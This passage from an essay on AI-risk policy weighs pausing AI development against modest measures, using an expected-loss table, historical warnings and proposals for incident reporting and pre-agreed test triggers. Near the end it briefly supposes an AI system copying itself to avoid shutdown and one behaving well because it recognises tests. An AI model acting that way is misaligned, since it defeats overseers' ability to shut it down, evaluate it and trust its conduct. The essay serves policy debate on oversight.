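| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 100 |
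| Modest measures | 0.8 | 80 |
| Long pause | 50.2 | 70 |

Modest measures beat doing nothing in both columns, so we can prefer them to inaction without knowing the risk. They also never do much worse than the best choice. But if the risk is 10%, they still leave an 8% chance that everyone dies. The pause becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 8%, and forecasters cannot establish whether it does. A government can start with modest measures before people agree on the odds, but that disagreement will matter again as soon as someone proposes a measure that requires much greater sacrifices.

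A government also cannot learn from a probability which modest measures to take. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners had not considered that people would want this power in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a ministry that knew the risk was exactly 3% would still need scenarios to decide whether to spend its money on laboratories, power stations or the supervision of AI companies.

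### Acting before the evidence arrives

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 3 October 2026), Irving wants governments to pause AI development now. He does not claim that his 50% estimate is precise. His argument is that the basic disputes about AI safety are still open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. Glavred reports that he doubts his estimate will fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity has either survived or not. If he is right, a government that waits for a decisive finding will not get one in time.

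Disasters have struck after people waited to act on warnings. Besides Challenger, Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* mentions the evidence of bad mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis and the studies that predicted a tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant. Such lists are one-sided because hardly anyone remembers warnings of disasters that never happened. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped when doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

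A pause could do much more harm than that. People might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a country that stopped alone might lose its lead to one that didn't. Enforcing a worldwide pause would also require close monitoring of computing, which a later government could use for other purposes. One argument for a pause is that a government can end it if it proves unnecessary, whereas extinction is permanent. That argument is weaker if governments would keep their monitoring powers after the reason for them had gone.

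Some early action is much less burdensome, because its purpose is to produce the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting for proof before regulating can make the proof harder to obtain. Companies hold most of the information about their own systems, so a government that waits for evidence of harm before requiring incident reports or access for outside testers may never see that evidence. Such rules take companies some time and make them give up some secrecy, but they would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small.

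Governments could also decide in advance what they will do if testers find, for example, that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. This avoids an unnecessary pause, and people may agree on which findings should trigger a response even if they disagree about the odds of catastrophe. But it only works if the warning comes before the dangerous system and the government keeps its promise. Irving expects no clear warning, and testers would not get one from a system that behaves well because it recognises the tests.
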